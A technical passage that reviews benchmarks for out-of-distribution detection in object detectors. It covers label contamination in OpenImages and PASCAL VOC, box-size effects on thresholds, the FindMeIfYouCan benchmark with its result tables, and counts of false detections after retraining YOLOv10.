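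In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, Wu, He and colleagues (2025) checked the OpenImages set with a detector trained on more than 500 classes. The detector found 220 known objects in 104 of the 1,852 images. These images were only 5.6% of the set, but the known objects in them made up 12.8% of the detections for PASCAL VOC and 13.8% for BDD100K, because detectors are good at finding the classes they were trained on. Wu and colleagues estimate that these images raised FPR@95 by 9.9 percentage points for PASCAL VOC and 5.6 for BDD100K.

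The first estimate looks high if only the boxes on known objects were at fault. The best of the seven OOD scores they tested on this pairing accepted 53.1% of the OOD boxes. If it accepted every known object, removing those boxes would lower its FPR@95 to

(53.1 − 12.8) / (100 − 12.8) = 46.2%

which is a drop of about 7 points. Wu and colleagues removed whole images, and therefore other boxes too, which may explain the rest.

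Some of the ID images contain OOD objects, as some of ImageNet-1k's validation images do. A few PASCAL VOC photographs show camels or penguins, for example, and the benchmark penalizes an OOD score for correctly rejecting them. Wu and colleagues estimate that 8.7% of the PASCAL VOC test images and 16.5% of the BDD100K ones contain at least one unknown object. In PASCAL VOC, these objects make up 746 of the 13,394 objects their model found, or 5.6%. If the detector boxed them all, rejecting them would exceed the 5% of ID detections that FPR@95 allows a score to reject. The real effect is smaller, because the detector leaves many of them unboxed.

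Wu and colleagues also tested the effect of removing unusual known objects, such as birds with rare shapes or colours, from the ID set. This lowered the FPR@95 of KNN from 53.8% to 44.7%, but the energy score's FPR@95 barely changed, from 93.1% to 93.0%. They recommend reporting results with and without these outliers. The results without them should be read with caution, since a deployed system can't exclude unusual birds. The rule for finding outliers also uses a distance measure taken from the KNN method, which probably explains some of KNN's large improvement.

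### Box size and the threshold

Even with perfect labels, a threshold that accepts 95% of all ID boxes can reject some kinds of box far more often than others. Lee and colleagues grouped boxes by size and by whether they touched the edge of the image. With PLUM's distance and a single threshold, the share of ID boxes rejected ranged from 0.05% to 20.1% between groups on PASCAL VOC, and from 0% to 36.6% on BDD100K. Small boxes and boxes at the edge were rejected most often.

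PLUM instead ranks each box against ID boxes from its own group, after adjusting for the remaining differences in size. The rejected share then ranged from 0.8% to 7.5% on PASCAL VOC and from 2.6% to 5.8% on BDD100K. The average AUROC on PASCAL VOC rose from 74.2% to 93.0% with the same features and distance measure.

A method's score on PASCAL VOC can therefore depend heavily on how it handles box size. With a single ranking for all boxes, the same distance scored 78.0% on the detector's logits and 74.2% on features from the last stage of its backbone, the part that extracts features from the whole image. With separate rankings, it scored 76.9% on the logits and 93.0% on the backbone features.

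### FindMeIfYouCan

Montoya and colleagues built FindMeIfYouCan by correcting and extending the VOS benchmark. They used the existing labels to remove images with training classes, then searched the remaining images for unlabelled objects from those classes. For detectors trained on PASCAL VOC, they divided the rest into near and far sets and added new images from COCO and OpenImages. The near sets contain objects that resemble a training class, such as zebras (horse), foxes and bears (dog) and laptops (television). For BDD100K, they only removed images that showed people. They call the resulting BDD100K sets "farther" because they are less similar to the training images, as measured by CLIP.

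| Training set | Group | COCO images | OpenImages images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | near | 1,174 | 908 |
| PASCAL VOC | far | 938 | 1,179 |
| BDD100K | farther | 1,873 | 1,695 |

The benchmark adds unknown recall, unknown precision, average precision for unknown objects and nOSE to the two older metrics. It corrects the labels and counts ignored objects, but the known and unknown objects still come from different images, so it leaves out WI.

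The next table shows AUROC, nOSE and unknown recall, in that order and in percent, for Faster R-CNN on the COCO sets. GEN sums √(p(1 − p)) over the class probabilities p, which gives a high value when the detector's prediction is uncertain. LaRD uses features from an intermediate layer. Its AUROC values are the best of three versions, so they slightly overstate its performance. The VOS row uses a detector trained with artificial outliers, and the other rows use an ordinary one.

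| Method | Near | Far | Farther |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEN | 87.4 / 14.3 / 26.1 | 84.5 / 8.7 / 11.0 | 78.8 / 2.0 / 3.0 |
| VOS | 90.0 / 20.5 / 24.6 | 89.1 / 9.6 / 11.3 | 84.8 / 1.8 / 4.7 |
| MSP | 73.8 / 33.5 / 10.2 | 77.3 / 15.2 / 5.2 | 80.0 / 3.3 / 1.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 59.8 / 44.6 / 0.2 | 64.9 / 20.6 / 0.1 | 89.5 / 2.0 / 3.1 |
| LaRD | 73.8 / 39.9 / 4.3 | 68.6 / 17.5 / 3.1 | 96.6 / 0.7 / 4.2 |

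The new metrics change the ranking. On the near set, VOS has the best AUROC, but GEN finds slightly more unknown objects and gives fewer of them a known label. On the farther set, LaRD's AUROC is almost 12 points higher than that of VOS, but VOS finds more unknown objects, though both find less than 5% of them. LaRD's AUROC of 96.6% measures how well it separates the reported boxes, and about 95% of the labelled unknown objects have no box.

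Montoya and colleagues conclude that near objects are easier to find than far ones, the reverse of the usual result in image classification. The reason becomes clearer if we split recall into two factors:

unknown recall = share of unknown objects boxed × share of those marked unknown

For GEN, this gives 40.4% × 64.6% = 26.1% on the near set and 19.7% × 55.8% = 11.0% on the far set. Most of the difference comes from the first factor. A detector trained to find horses will probably draw a box around a zebra, but it is less likely to draw one around an object unlike anything in its training set. Post-hoc scores can't fix this, because they apply only to boxes that the detector has already reported.

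The type of detector matters as much as the OOD score. GEN detected 26.1% of the near objects in COCO on Faster R-CNN but none on RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector. The Mahalanobis distance detected 0.2% on Faster R-CNN and 22.8% on RT-DETR. The RT-DETR results on COCO should be treated with caution because Montoya and colleagues started from a version already trained on COCO, whose classes include zebra, bear and laptop. The network had therefore learned many of the "unknown" objects before its final training.

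Across all methods, detectors and test sets, AUROC and FPR@95 correlated moderately with most of the new metrics (absolute correlations between 0.56 and 0.70), but not with unknown precision. For the ordinary Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K, at most 27% of the boxes marked unknown covered a labelled unknown object. Some of the others may have covered unlabelled ones, so true precision could be higher. Montoya and colleagues therefore keep AUROC and FPR@95, which don't depend on boxes around the unknown objects.

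### Counting false detections

Wu and colleagues count it as an error when a detector draws a box around an unknown object, and as a success when it ignores the object. They built two test sets, Near-OoD and Far-OoD, each with 1,000 images from OpenImages. Far-OoD also includes backgrounds without recognisable objects. To exclude known objects, they ran YOLOE, a detector that searches for any class given by name, and discarded every image in which it found a training class with a confidence of at least 0.25. A person can check the remaining images, but this step is optional. The filter may make Near-OoD easier, because it discards images of unknown objects that YOLOE mistakes for a training class, such as a zebra mistaken for a horse.

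Their main metric is the number of boxes left on the OOD images. They used it to test a form of outlier exposure, which fine-tunes an existing detector on about 2,000 images of objects similar to the known classes and treats those objects as background. The table gives the counts for YOLOv10, a fast detector, with and without KNN as an additional OOD score.

| Training set and test set | Original | Original with KNN | Retrained | Retrained with KNN |
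|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, Near-OoD | 946 | 443 | 326 | 134 |
| PASCAL VOC, Far-OoD | 440 | 174 | 131 | 60 |
| BDD100K, Near-OoD | 701 | 363 | 133 | 80 |
| BDD100K, Far-OoD | 666 | 371 | 85 | 47 |

The third row shows that FPR@95 can be misleading when the detector itself changes. KNN accepted 363 of the original detector's 701 boxes (52%) and 80 of the retrained detector's 133 (60%). The acceptance rate rose even though the number of false detections KNN accepted fell by 78%. Retraining had removed many of the false boxes before KNN scored them.

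A detector that never reports anything would get a perfect count. Wu and colleagues guard against this by also measuring mAP on the known classes, which fell by only about one point in the version they selected for BDD100K. But mAP doesn't measure whether the system notices unknown objects. The retrained detector is better for counting horses, but it would omit many boxes that a car could use to avoid obstacles.
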